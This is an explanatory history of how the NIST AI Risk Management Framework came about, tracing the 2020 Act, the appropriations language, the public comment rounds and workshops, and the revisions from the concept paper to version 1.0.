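# How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework Came About, from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to Version 1.0

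## What Congress ordered, and how the order was written

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems, for any organization that designs, builds or uses them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first full edition, version 1.0, on January 26, 2023. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the country's reference measurements, tests technologies such as facial recognition software, and takes part in the bodies that write technical standards. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or take a product off the market. Congress directed NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act), which despite its name became law on January 1, 2021.

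A NIST framework is an organized list of results that an organization might aim for, with references to standards and practices that help achieve them. The organization decides which results matter in its own case, whereas a technical standard sets fixed requirements, such as the dimensions of a screw thread. "Voluntary" means that the framework itself carries no penalty for those who ignore it, but a contract or a separate government order can still require its use. In 2017, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework.

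That 2014 Cybersecurity Framework and the Privacy Framework of January 2020 were the two models for the AI document. Both have a Core, which lists outcomes under a few headings called functions (Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover in the 2014 text) and divides each function into categories and subcategories. With either framework, an organization can draw up a Profile, a selection of the Core's outcomes that fits its sector or use. Both also include Implementation Tiers, a scale for judging how thorough an organization's risk management is.

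NIST had also begun work on AI. An executive order of February 2019 (EO 13859) directed it to plan the federal government's role in AI standards. The plan it delivered that August, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, recommended, among other things, research on how to build trustworthiness into standards. In March 2021, after Congress had given NIST its order, the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body that Congress had created in 2018, recommended that NIST provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and tools for evaluating AI models.

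### From bill to law

The order began in H.R. 6216. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced the bill on March 12, 2020, with the committee's senior Republican, Frank Lucas, and two more members from each party. One finding in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) was that universities, companies and agencies lacked standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI systems before and after deployment. Section 301 would have required NIST to work on a risk management framework. BSA (2020), a trade association of software companies, praised the "NIST-led process" on the day the bill was introduced. The bill "died in committee," according to LegiScan's tracking page, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020).

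Its supporters had a second route, through the yearly spending bills. When a congressional committee sends a bill to the floor, it attaches a written report, in which it often gives agencies instructions that are not in the bill. This report language is not law, but agencies generally follow it because the same committee will write their budget again the next year. On June 1, 2020, five industry groups wrote to the leaders of the House subcommittee that funds NIST, asking for report language "such as the proposals by Rep. Brenda Lawrence and Rep ..." that would direct NIST to start developing an AI risk management framework. The letter, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), was signed by BSA, the Chamber's own technology center, the Computing Technology Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Information Technology Industry Council.

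The groups conceded that AI systems affecting access to credit, housing or employment could fail unexpectedly, produce biased outcomes or lack safeguards for accountability. They argued that these risks differ so much from one application to the next that no single technical or policy solution would fit, and that organizations needed a way to manage risk throughout a system's life. Because NIST had already written such frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, they thought it should write this one too, "in close collaboration with stakeholders." They also wrote that a NIST framework would send a signal to US trading partners that were then considering their own AI policies.

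Six weeks later, on July 16, the House Committee on Appropriations issued House Report 116-455, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2021* (2020). Under the heading "Framework for Managing AI Risks," the report directed NIST to set up a "multi-stakeholder process," in which companies, researchers, civil society and government all take part. As written, this process was only to identify the steps needed to develop a framework. NIST had 180 days from the bill's enactment to establish how it would engage these groups and to identify a timeline, and it was to give the committee biannual updates until the framework was finished and public.

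That direction stood in the final spending law, in a stronger form. Congress settled its 2021 spending in December 2020. The *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Lowey*, which accompanied the deal and appears in the Congressional Record, includes a general rule that House report language keeps its weight unless the statement provides otherwise. For the AI framework, the negotiators "modified" the House language so that NIST's process was now "for the development of an AI Risk Management Framework," the name the document eventually took. They kept the 180 days and described the work ahead as a "multi-year" process, but did not repeat the request for biannual updates. The text leaves unclear whether that request survived. One could argue that it did under the general rule, since nobody expressly cancelled it, or that the new paragraph replaced the old one entirely.

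The spending law took effect on December 27, 2020, so the 180 days ended on June 25, 2021. NIST therefore had an instruction from the appropriations committees a few days before it had one in statute.

Meanwhile, the contents of H.R. 6216 were added to the annual defense authorization bill, to which members like to attach other legislation because Congress passes it every year. On July 20, 2020, the House defense bill had only four divisions, as printed in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020). By mid-September it also had a Division E on AI. Four industry groups then asked the armed services committee to keep the framework provision in the final bill, in a letter that the Chamber published as *Coalition Letter Advocating for Federal Investment in AI R&D* (2020). Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National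 Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) noted that the final Division E also drew on the Senate proposals S. 1558 and S. 3891.

President Trump vetoed the defense bill on December 23. His main stated objections were to legal protections for online platforms and the renaming of military bases. The House overrode the veto on December 28 and the Senate on January 1, 2021, making the bill Public Law 116-283. AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* wrongly gives January 1 as the date of signature, though no president signed the Act. Other reference pages misdate it to 2020, presumably because of the title.

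### What section 5301 requires

Section 5301 of the Act adds a section on AI to NIST's governing statute, which dates to 1901. The current text is in section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress has amended it once, in August 2022, to let NIST set up testbeds for AI systems. The amendment did not change subsection (c), which covers the framework.

Under subsection (c), NIST's director "shall work to develop" a framework no later than two years after January 1, 2021. Read literally, the deadline applies to working on the framework, not finishing it, so an agency still drafting on January 1, 2023 could say that it had complied. Subsections (e) and (f), on data sharing and the documentation of data sets, give this reading some support, because there the director simply "shall" develop guidance and best practices within one year. The next sentence of subsection (c) counts against it,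 because it lists what "the framework shall" do, which assumes that a framework will exist. The phrase "work to develop" was already in H.R. 6216, so it was not a late change to soften the requirement.

The director must also "periodically update" the framework, though Congress set no interval for doing so. This duty has no end date, whereas the National AI Initiative, the wider federal program that the Act created, expires after ten years.

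Congress directed NIST to do all this with other public and private organizations, but named only two, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Both fund research, and neither regulates the areas where AI decisions affect people most directly, such as lending or hiring.

Six requirements follow for the content:

1. The framework must identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices, methods and processes for developing trustworthy AI systems, for assessing how trustworthy a system is, and for mitigating risks from AI systems.
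2. It must establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. Congress named twelve: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. It added "other properties" that are common across all sectors.
3. It must provide case studies of its own implementation.
4. It must align with international standards, "as appropriate."
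5. It must incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices. A voluntary consensus standard is one that an open standards body has agreed on and that binds no one by itself.
6. It must not prescribe or require particular information or communications technology products or services.

Congress left it to NIST to define "trustworthy." The Act uses the phrase "trustworthy artificial intelligence" many times, and its purposes include leading the world in developing and using such systems. But "trustworthy" is not among the eleven terms it defines, which are reproduced in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021). The Act does define AI, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

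The twelve aspects also differ in kind. Safety and privacy are desirable qualities in a system, bias is a defect, and ethics is a field of study. Validation and verification are checks that engineers carry out, the first to confirm that a system serves its intended purpose and the second to confirm that it meets its specification. The section does not rank the twelve or address conflicts among them, such as when collecting data on people's race to test for fairness reduces their privacy. Congress told NIST to define and characterize these aspects but did not tell it to set a threshold that a system must reach on any of them.

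The case studies of implementation raise a timing problem, because no organization can implement the framework before it exists. NIST could have organizations try out a draft, or add the cases later under its duty to update the framework, but Congress did not indicate which it expected.

### Outside input as a legal duty

Section 5302, a separate provision, governs how NIST carries out the new section. The director "shall" solicit input from university researchers, private sector experts, federal agencies and laboratories, state, tribal and local governments, civil society groups and other relevant stakeholders. The director must also solicit input from experts in social science, technology ethics and law.

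The duty to take public comment is weaker. NIST must provide an opportunity for it on "guidelines and best practices developed as part of the Initiative, as appropriate." The phrase "as appropriate" leaves NIST room to decide when comment is called for. Congress also did not fix the number of drafts, require workshops, or oblige NIST to answer the comments it received. When a regulator writes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike the rule down if it fails to. A voluntary framework does not go through that procedure, so section 5302 is the main statutory guarantee that outsiders would be heard. NIST could choose how to take comment, and it began in July 2021 with a request for information, a published notice in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting anything.

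H.R. 6216 had an almost identical passage, but it left out tribal governments and contained what looks like a drafting slip. It applied the duty to activities "under this subsection," which dealt only with outreach. The Act instead refers to the whole of NIST's new AI section, so the duty clearly covers the framework.

### How the bill's framework differs from the Act's

The wording of the framework order changed more. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, *H.R. 6216* (2020), contained seven requirements, while the Act contains six.

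| Subject | H.R. 6216, March 2020 | The Act, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, practices and processes | For assessing trustworthiness and mitigating risks "to" AI systems | For developing trustworthy systems, assessing trustworthiness and mitigating risks "from" AI systems |
| Definitions | "Aspects and levels" of trustworthiness; eleven aspects named | "Aspects" only; twelve named, with interpretability added |
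| Carrying it out | "Guidance and implementation steps" for risk management | No such requirement |
| Case studies | "Sector-specific" | Any |
| International standards | Align "to the fullest extent possible" | Align "as appropriate" |
| Voluntary consensus standards | Align with them and incorporate them | Incorporate them |
| Must not require | Specific solutions, or specific technology products or services | Specific technology products or services |

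On the whole, NIST's assignment became broader in subject and lighter in detail.

The smallest edit, which changed risks "to" AI systems into risks "from" them, matters most. A risk to an AI system is something that might happen to it, such as an attacker corrupting its training data or feeding it an input designed to fool it. A risk from an AI system is harm it might do to people, such as denying a loan to someone who should have had it. Under the bill's wording, NIST could have met that clause with little more than a security manual, although the definitions would still have brought in fairness and privacy. The Act clearly makes harm to people and society part of NIST's job. It also still covers attacks on AI systems, since security and robustness remain among the twelve aspects.

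The word "developing" also widens the assignment. The bill called for ways to assess systems and reduce their risks, which is possible with a finished product. The Act adds a call for ways to build trustworthy systems, so the framework has to cover design and be useful to developers as well as to buyers and auditors. Because the Act adds interpretability, NIST has to define it alongside explainability, although many people use the two words interchangeably.

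The other edits gave NIST more room. Levels of trustworthiness would have required some kind of scale for ranking systems, which NIST could still create but no longer had to. With the "implementation steps" removed, NIST had to give organizations practices and processes, but not step-by-step instructions for using the framework. Case studies no longer had to come from particular sectors, so a few general examples would be enough, where the bill would have required, say, one from health care and one from banking.

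The change for international standards is one of degree. "To the fullest extent possible" would have put the burden on NIST to explain any departure from them, while "as appropriate" lets the agency judge where to align with them. The provision on voluntary consensus standards was weakened less than the table might suggest, because NIST still has to incorporate them, which is a stronger commitment than aligning with them.

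With the ban on "specific solutions" dropped, NIST may now call for a particular method, such as a certain type of bias test, as long as it does not require anyone to buy a particular product or service. This makes little practical difference in a voluntary document, since nobody has to use the method.

Outside the framework clause, the Act also changed "shall" to "may" in the bill's provision on the director's support for research on measuring trustworthy AI. NIST therefore had to produce the framework, but much of the research that would help organizations measure what the framework calls for was optional.

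### The money

Congress authorized $64 million for NIST's work under section 5301 in fiscal year 2021, $70.4 million in 2022, $77.44 million in 2023, $85.18 million in 2024 and $93.7 million in 2025, the same figures as in H.R. 6216. The total of about $391 million over five years covers everything in the section, from data sets to standards meetings, with no separate amount for the framework.

An authorization only permits Congress to provide up to a certain amount. NIST can't spend any of it until a separate appropriations law supplies the funds. Inside Global Tech, for example, confused the two when it wrote that Congress had "appropriated $400 million to NIST through FY 2025."

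NIST received much less than the $64 million authorized for 2021. The House committee had proposed at least $10 million more for AI than the year before, and the final deal provided at least $6.5 million more. According to *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Schwarber, 2021), NIST had not reported its 2020 figure in its latest budget documents, so the 2021 total has to be worked out from the following year's request. NIST (2021) asked for an extra $15 million for trustworthy AI in 2022, which would have brought its AI funding to $45 million, according to *FY22 Budget Outlook* (Ambrose, 2021). Subtracting the increase gives about $30 million for 2021, a little under half of the authorized amount. The method seems sound, because the same subtraction for quantum research, where the request was $62 million after a $15 million increase, gives $47 million, and Congress had directed at least $46.5 million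 there.

In the end, Congress told NIST only to keep AI funding at least level for 2022, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The extra $15 million was therefore not guaranteed. The minimum was roughly $30 million, although the Act had authorized $70.4 million for that year. NIST also had to turn the public's first comments into a draft in 2022.

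## How NIST gathered public input

NIST opened its consultation on July 29, 2021, with a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of official notices (86 FR 40810). The appropriations committees' deadline for establishing such a process had passed five weeks earlier. NIST had no draft to show yet, but it listed twelve topics for comment, including how organizations currently manage AI risks, which standards and tools they use, and how regulation affects that work. It also asked how to structure the framework and whether to include governance issues such as the make-up of design teams and ways for people to seek redress.

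NIST started with eight proposed attributes for the framework, one of which was that it be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive." The framework would give organizations a catalog of outcomes and approaches to choose from rather than a uniform set of requirements. Respondents could criticize these attributes, but Congress had already decided that the framework would be voluntary.

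NIST also proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI: accuracy, explainability and interpretability (counted as one), reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security (including resilience), and the mitigation of harmful bias. It separately named three "principles": transparency, fairness and accountability. Nine of the Act's twelve aspects of trustworthiness appear in these lists. NIST left out ethics, validation and verification, and added accuracy, reliability and accountability. It wrote in the notice that ethical values have no objective standard, which may be why it left out ethics.

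NIST first gave respondents three weeks to comment, until August 19. Some asked for more time, and NIST moved the deadline to September 15. The extension notice, the Federal Register's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), came out on August 24, after the old deadline, so NIST promised to treat any comments that had arrived in between as timely.

In its announcement of the RFI, NIST (2021) promised a "consensus-driven, collaborative process." Elham Tabassi, who coordinated the work, hoped this would encourage wide adoption. But NIST did not explain in the RFI how it would decide whether there was consensus. There was no voting procedure, and NIST staff would write the framework.

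### What the respondents wanted

NIST received 106 responses and published an analysis of them on October 15, a month after the deadline. The main themes were the need for shared definitions, AI's effects on society, a preference for a catalog of outcomes over uniform requirements, attention to the whole life cycle of a system, governance, and metrics.

The themes are weaker evidence of public opinion than they look, because several were already in the RFI. In it, NIST had proposed common definitions, outcomes and coverage of every life cycle phase, and had included governance as one of twelve topics. NIST had also encouraged people to answer on a template. It later quoted a respondent's call for a "catalog of outcomes," a phrase from the RFI.

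The endnotes to the analysis are also unreliable. A comparison with the original filings shows that NIST swapped some of the credits. For example, a quotation about AI catastrophes comes from the filing by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, but NIST credited it to another respondent.

The respondents disagreed widely in their filings. Microsoft (2021) wanted a voluntary framework with the same structure as NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. It argued that detailed requirements, for instance on the composition of data sets, would quickly become outdated. It also wanted NIST to concentrate on the riskiest uses, such as those that affect people's legal rights or their access to health care and education. Microsoft argued that risk depends on how a system is used, and gave the example of a restaurant that buys a text analysis service. Searching customer reviews for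 positive feedback carries little risk, but using the same service to scan job applicants' CVs has more potential for harm. Microsoft concluded that the organization deploying a system is best placed to deal with the risks of its particular use, and that the developer should help by sharing what it knows about the design.

Color of Change, a racial justice organization, asked NIST to go beyond a voluntary guide and require firms to test their systems for bias before deployment and regularly afterwards (Rejouis, 2021, *Comments of Color Of Change*). Firms would have to suspend any system found to discriminate until they had removed the bias. One example was a formula for kidney function. In the United States, patients become eligible for a transplant when their score falls below 20. Jordan Crowley, who has one Black and three White grandparents, scored 21 because his doctors entered him as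 Black. If they had entered him as White, he would have scored 17 and been eligible.

Rejouis also wanted federal auditors, because companies that hire their own could misrepresent the results. She proposed that developers and users share liability, and called the industry's argument over which of them should bear it a distraction. Microsoft has a point that a developer often cannot see what its customers do with a general-purpose service. But a developer has less reason to find out about risks it can leave to its customers, and shared liability was meant to discourage this "willful ignorance."

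NIST is not a regulator, so it could not have granted most of these requests. In response to Color of Change, it could at most recommend bias testing and describe how to do it well.

The requests in UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) were easier to fit into a voluntary document. Its six signatories wanted NIST to cover harm to society as a whole, including disinformation, human rights violations and global catastrophes. They thought it was not enough to assess only the uses a designer intends, since people will find others. They also recommended independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and standard templates for developers to report incidents voluntarily.

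The Berkeley group and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce disagreed over the word "avoiding" in the RFI. NIST had listed avoiding a risk as one possible response, along with mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting it. The Chamber's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021) objected that avoiding risk is infeasible for any technology. The Berkeley researchers wanted NIST to encourage organizations to consider avoiding some AI systems entirely. In risk management, the word usually means declining an activity because of its risk, which is feasible and is how the Berkeley group used it. The Chamber seems to have read it as a demand to eliminate all risk.

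The Chamber also warned against basing requirements on immature concepts, and gave "explainability" as an example. The Act obliged NIST to define explainability, but NIST could do so without setting a requirement.

### The draft taxonomy

The Chamber and the Berkeley researchers both asked NIST to explain the difference between a "characteristic" and a "principle," and the Chamber also asked which of the two privacy was. NIST responded within a month with a draft paper, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), which was meant in part to clarify that distinction. It was published on the same day as the analysis.

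In the paper, NIST sorted the properties by how one could assess them:

| Group | Properties | How to assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical attributes | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, security and resilience | Measurement that needs little human input |
| Socio-technical attributes | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias | Human judgment, sometimes supported by measurements |
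| Guiding principles | Fairness, accountability, transparency | Social values that depend on context, with no consistent measure across fields |

The taxonomy gave working definitions of the eight characteristics that the RFI had only named. A model is reliable if it is free from measurement bias and small changes in its input do not change its output. It is robust if it works in settings other than those it was trained for, and resilient if it withstands deliberate attacks and unexpected changes. NIST also separated explainability from interpretability. Explainability concerns whether a user understands how a model works, such as what output to expect from a given input, while interpretability concerns whether the user can make sense of the output for the decision at hand. A bank employee might know roughly how a credit model calculates its scores but not whether a score of 610 is a good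 reason to refuse a loan.

The grouping is useful in practice because a company can write a maximum error rate into a contract and test for it automatically, but people have to decide how much safety is enough. NIST compared that decision to drug approval, where experts judge whether a medicine is safe by the current state of the field and by society's expectations. It also acknowledged that fairness and privacy can conflict, a problem the Act had left unresolved.

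NIST's answer to the Chamber was inconsistent on privacy, though. The paper first listed privacy among the broad social values, with fairness and accountability, and three pages later discussed it as a socio-technical attribute. It did the reverse with transparency. The paper was still a draft, and NIST presented it as a basis for discussion. NIST also matched the three groups to AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and a US executive order, an early step toward the international alignment that Congress had requested.

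### Three workshops and three more rounds of comment

NIST next held a workshop, then published text for public comment three more times. Each of these comment periods lasted about six weeks.

| Text | Comment period | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| RFI | July 29 to September 15, 2021 | October 19–21, 2021 |
| Concept paper | December 13, 2021 to January 25, 2022 | None |
| Initial draft | March 17 to April 29, 2022 | March 29–31, 2022 |
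| Second draft | August 18 to September 29, 2022 | October 18–19, 2022 |

The first workshop took place online, with nine panels over three days, according to NIST's event page (2021). The first day covered the need for a framework and how different sectors handle risk, the second covered measuring trustworthiness, and the third covered the structure of the document. Participants discussed the RFI responses and the taxonomy, which they had received only four days earlier. They could answer polls and chat with NIST staff on Slack. Frank Lucas, one of the sponsors of H.R. 6216, gave opening remarks. The page does not include attendance figures.

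The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) told its members that participants at the second workshop discussed the initial draft for two days and harmful bias on the third. The workshop fell within the comment period, so people could draw on it in their written comments. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2022), a Washington think tank, did so in April and praised NIST for the open discussion.

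The third workshop covered the second draft. It gave people a last chance to speak, but it began nearly three weeks after comments had closed, too late to inform written submissions. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, still hoped to settle "remaining concerns" there when it wrote its third round of comments, *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (2022).

When NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, it reported about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organizations. That averages fewer than two per organization, but some took part much more often. UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 2nd Draft and Initial Draft Playbook*, for example, lists the researchers' earlier responses to the RFI, the concept paper and the initial draft, which made this their fourth response.

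### Who was heard

NIST solicited input from a range of groups, as Section 5302 required. In the RFI, it invited industry, civil society, universities and every level of government, including tribal governments. It also invited foreign governments and standards bodies, which Congress had not named. The RFI did not mention the experts in social science, technology ethics and law whom the Act also lists, but NIST later brought in at least some of that expertise. For example, Maggie Little of Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics moderated a panel at the first workshop. NIST also took written comments four times, though the Act required an opportunity for public comment only "as appropriate."

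Although NIST invited everyone to take part, industry had a larger role than civil society on some workshop panels. NIST's page for the first workshop suggested participants from "government, industry, and academia" but did not mention civil society. Civil society groups did take part, and Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance spoke on the panel about different sectors. But employees of Microsoft and Google moderated the panels on technical characteristics and on governance. At the second workshop, all the speakers on the panel about the framework's Govern function came from Microsoft, Wells Fargo and Accenture (NIST, 2022). These companies know a lot about running AI systems, but nobody on that panel represented the people those systems evaluate.

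Those people were also the least likely to respond to a notice in the Federal Register, so organizations such as Rejouis's had to speak for them. She pointed out that the average person is unlikely to know that an algorithm was involved in a decision, or that its result was biased.

Civil rights groups were more visible in NIST's parallel work on bias. FedScoop reported that the NAACP, the Southern Poverty Law Center and 32 other organizations sent 12 recommendations on NIST's bias proposal and process. They wanted any analysis of AI risk to come with an analysis of discrimination. NIST revised its bias publication in March 2022 to reflect public comments and devoted a day of its second workshop to the subject.

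Englander and Wang (2021), in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, told NIST that it needed to be "proactively reaching out" to AI safety researchers instead of waiting for them to respond. In its general account of its outreach, on the page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST says that from the start it offered people with a broad range of expertise the chance to attend workshops, answer the RFI and review drafts. Offering those opportunities is not quite the same as approaching AI safety researchers directly, as Englander and Wang had asked. Outside NIST, a post on a forum for effective altruists urged AI organizations to comment, and Barrett, one of the Berkeley signatories, offered there to discuss submissions with anyone preparing one.

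NIST published the comments but did not answer them one by one. It summarized the responses to the RFI by theme, and after that respondents mostly had to check the next draft to see whether NIST had acted on their comments. Microsoft (2022) wrote that the second draft had incorporated feedback from the company and others, including on impact assessments. The Urban Institute's *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022) says that NIST had addressed many of the points that researchers affiliated with the think tank had raised in a listening session. NIST published this letter although it was dated May 5, six days after the deadline.

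Other commenters could tell that they had not persuaded NIST, but they could not tell why. The Information Technology Industry Council commented on the concept paper, the initial draft, and the second draft, and each time it asked for more detail on what happens to an AI system after deployment, up to its retirement.

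## How the text changed from concept paper to version 1.0

NIST did not answer comments one by one, so the main evidence of how it used them is the text, which it published in four stages over thirteen months. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) is eight pages long and dated December 13, 2021, though NIST released it a day later (NIST, 2021). The initial draft of March 17, 2022 has 20 numbered pages, and the second draft of August 18 has 31. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), has 42.

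| | Concept paper | Initial draft | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | Likelihood and consequences, good or bad | Likelihood and severity of harm | Likelihood and size of consequences, good or bad | As in the second draft |
| Audience | Developers, deployers and evaluators; people at risk of harm as a "motivating factor" | Four stakeholder groups, including the general public | "AI actors" along the OECD's life cycle, advised by affected people and outside groups | As in the second draft |
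| Trustworthiness characteristics | None listed | Twelve, in three groups | Seven, ungrouped | The same seven, with fairness moved to the end |
| Order of functions | Map, Measure, Manage, Govern | Map, Measure, Manage, Govern | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage |
| Categories and subcategories | 12 sample categories, no subcategories | 16 and 44 | 19 and 60 | 19 and 72 |
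| Profiles | Yes | Defined, but details deferred | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation Tiers | Yes | No | No | No |

### The plan in the concept paper

In the concept paper, NIST listed eight attributes for the framework. It was to be developed through an open, consensus-driven process, use plain language and a common vocabulary, and fit into an organization's existing risk management. It was also to suit both AI in general and particular uses, work under any country's laws, and be easy to update. NIST added "cost-effective" to the qualities it had named in the RFI. In the initial draft it rearranged the eight attributes into ten and replaced "cost-effective" with "resource efficient," and in the second draft it added "pro-innovation." NIST wrote in version 1.0 that the attributes had "remained intact." Most of their content had, but the list had changed.

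NIST took the Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers from its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, but it gave the Core new functions. Under the Map function, a bank that wants to score loan applicants with a model would describe how it will use the scores and list what could go wrong, such as refusing people who would have repaid. Under Measure, it would test how often that happens and to whom. Under Manage, it would decide whether to fix the model, restrict it, accept the risk or drop the project. Govern covers the policies, staff roles and culture that make the other three work.

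NIST acknowledged in a note that Govern could have come first. It put the function last "to emphasize its importance as a continual requirement," since governance that is strong only in a system's early stages does not work. The argument is slightly odd, because readers could just as easily take last place to mean that governance comes at the end. In the second draft NIST moved Govern to the front without explaining why, and missed one sentence that still had the old order. It kept the point about governance being a continual requirement, which it had earlier used to justify putting Govern last. The new order has the practical advantage of matching NIST's advice that most users set up Govern first and then start on Map.

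The definition of risk changed twice. In the concept paper, NIST included good outcomes in the definition because it saw AI risk management as a way to find benefits as well as prevent harm. In the initial draft, it defined risk as the extent to which something is "negatively influenced" by a possible event, although it mentioned that international standards allow for positive risks. It returned to the broad definition in the second draft. Avanade, a technology consulting firm that annotated both drafts, objected that most risk managers do not work this way and asked for an explanation. NIST kept the definition, but in version 1.0 it often wrote "negative risk" when it meant harm.

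### How the Tiers disappeared

The Implementation Tiers, the proposed scale for judging an organization's risk management, lasted three months. In a note at the front of the initial draft, NIST wrote that it had left them out and might add them later "if stakeholders consider them to be a helpful feature." It gave no reason for leaving them out. The second draft and version 1.0 also omit the Tiers, and neither has a note about them.

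Profiles served part of the same purpose. In the second draft, NIST introduced a Current Profile, which records how an organization manages AI risks now, and a Target Profile, which records how it wants to manage them. The organization can compare the two to find gaps and estimate the staff and money it needs to close them. But because each organization sets its own target, a customer could not use Profiles to rank two suppliers, as it might have with a common scale. In version 1.0, NIST added a third kind, the cross-sectoral Profile, for matters that many industries share, such as the use of large language models.

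### What the second draft added

The second draft was the biggest revision. The initial draft defined AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data," which leaves out systems that follow rules written by hand. The second draft replaced this with a definition adapted from the OECD and the international standards bodies, which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. NIST dropped "human-defined" in version 1.0.

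NIST also rebuilt the section on the audience around the OECD's model of an AI system's life cycle, which it modified to give more weight to testing throughout. The model has four working dimensions: the application context, the data and input, the AI model, and the task and output. The people who design, build, deploy, evaluate or buy systems in these dimensions are the framework's main audience. A fifth dimension, "People & Planet," covers end users, affected communities, advocacy groups and others whose role is to advise the main audience. An appendix describes each role's tasks.

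This solved a problem in the initial draft, which put operators and evaluators in a single group. Avanade had pointed out that some risks come from how people operate a system, for example in surveillance, which puts operators in a very different position from auditors. The change mattered less for people harmed by AI. In all four texts, NIST wanted organizations to hear from those people but never gave them a say in the final decision.

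Another new appendix explains how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. An AI system's data may not represent the setting where people use it, or may become outdated. Changes during training can alter how the system performs, and failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict. Standards for testing are also underdeveloped. NIST added that existing security and privacy guidance could not fully address certain attacks on AI, such as model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a certain person's data was used in training. In version 1.0, NIST added generative AI to the list of things that existing guidance could not handle.

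The trustworthiness characteristics also changed. The initial draft kept the three groups from the October 2021 taxonomy and the inconsistency about transparency. In the second draft, NIST replaced the groups with a single list: valid and reliable, safe, fair with bias managed, secure and resilient, transparent and accountable, explainable and interpretable, and privacy-enhanced. In *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, the UC Berkeley researchers Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and colleagues (2022) called the old split confusing and approved of the message that every characteristic requires human judgment. But the single list makes it harder for readers to see which properties a company can largely test by machine.

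In version 1.0, NIST gave the list some structure again by making "valid and reliable" the foundation for the other characteristics and relating "accountable and transparent" to all of them. It also changed "bias" to "harmful bias."

The Core grew with each draft, partly because NIST split existing entries. In the initial draft, a single subcategory of Measure covered accuracy, privacy, safety, bias and several other properties. By the second draft, most of these had their own subcategory, and NIST had added one on the environmental impact of training models. Transparency and accountability got theirs only in version 1.0.

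### Comments and the changes that followed

More than one respondent may have asked for the same change, so a change that follows a comment does not prove that the comment caused it. The evidence is stronger when NIST used a respondent's exact words.

Comments on the definition of safety had conflicting effects. Avanade objected that the initial draft seemed to cover only physical safety, not mental health. In the second draft, NIST wrote that AI systems should not cause "physical or psychological harm," presenting this as part of a quotation from an international standard. Another respondent pointed out that the standard does not contain those words. NIST removed them from version 1.0, which made the quotation accurate but lost the explicit mention of psychological harm. The definition still covers danger to "human life, health, property, or the environment."

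Some of the Berkeley group's edits appear in version 1.0 almost word for word. Barrett and colleagues proposed a sentence that organizations' risk management "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks," and NIST used it. They also asked NIST to mention "abuse/misuse" of a model next to its use, and NIST did. The second draft called for evidence that the "deployed product" is safe, which a company could read as permission to test after release. The researchers suggested "to be deployed" instead, and version 1.0 uses that wording.

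NIST granted about half of a larger request from Barrett and colleagues. In the initial draft, NIST called for measuring and responding to all the risks that an organization listed, but in the second draft it limited both steps to the "most significant" ones. Barrett and colleagues warned that organizations might then ignore smaller risks that would be cheap to fix. In version 1.0, NIST called for measuring the listed risks "starting with the most significant," which includes the smaller ones again, but it called for planned responses only to risks "deemed high priority."

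The respondent who had corrected the safety definition was more concerned that NIST was being too negative about AI. The second draft described bias spreading "at a speed and scale far beyond" traditional discrimination. The respondent found this alarmist and wanted it deleted. In version 1.0, NIST wrote only that AI can "potentially increase the speed and scale of biases." NIST also adopted the respondent's point that AI can reduce unfair outcomes "with proper controls."

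The same respondent proposed two sentences on the roles of developers and deployers. According to the first, a developer who offers a pre-trained model may see its risks differently from the company that deploys it. NIST copied about twenty consecutive words of this sentence. The second would have made the deployer responsible for creating a trustworthy system for its particular use. NIST instead wrote that everyone involved shares this responsibility. Microsoft and Color of Change had already disagreed in 2021 about how responsibility should be divided.

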